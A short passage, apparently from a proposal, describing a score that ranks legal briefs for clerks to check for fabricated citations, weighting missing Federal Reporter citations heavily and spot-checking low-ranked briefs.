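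A document score could rank those briefs for checking. A missing Federal Reporter citation would count as much stronger evidence of fabrication than a missing Westlaw number. The score would also include whatever a reviewing model found in the cited opinions that the database does contain. Clerks could then work down the list as far as time allowed and check a few random briefs from the bottom to see what they were missing.
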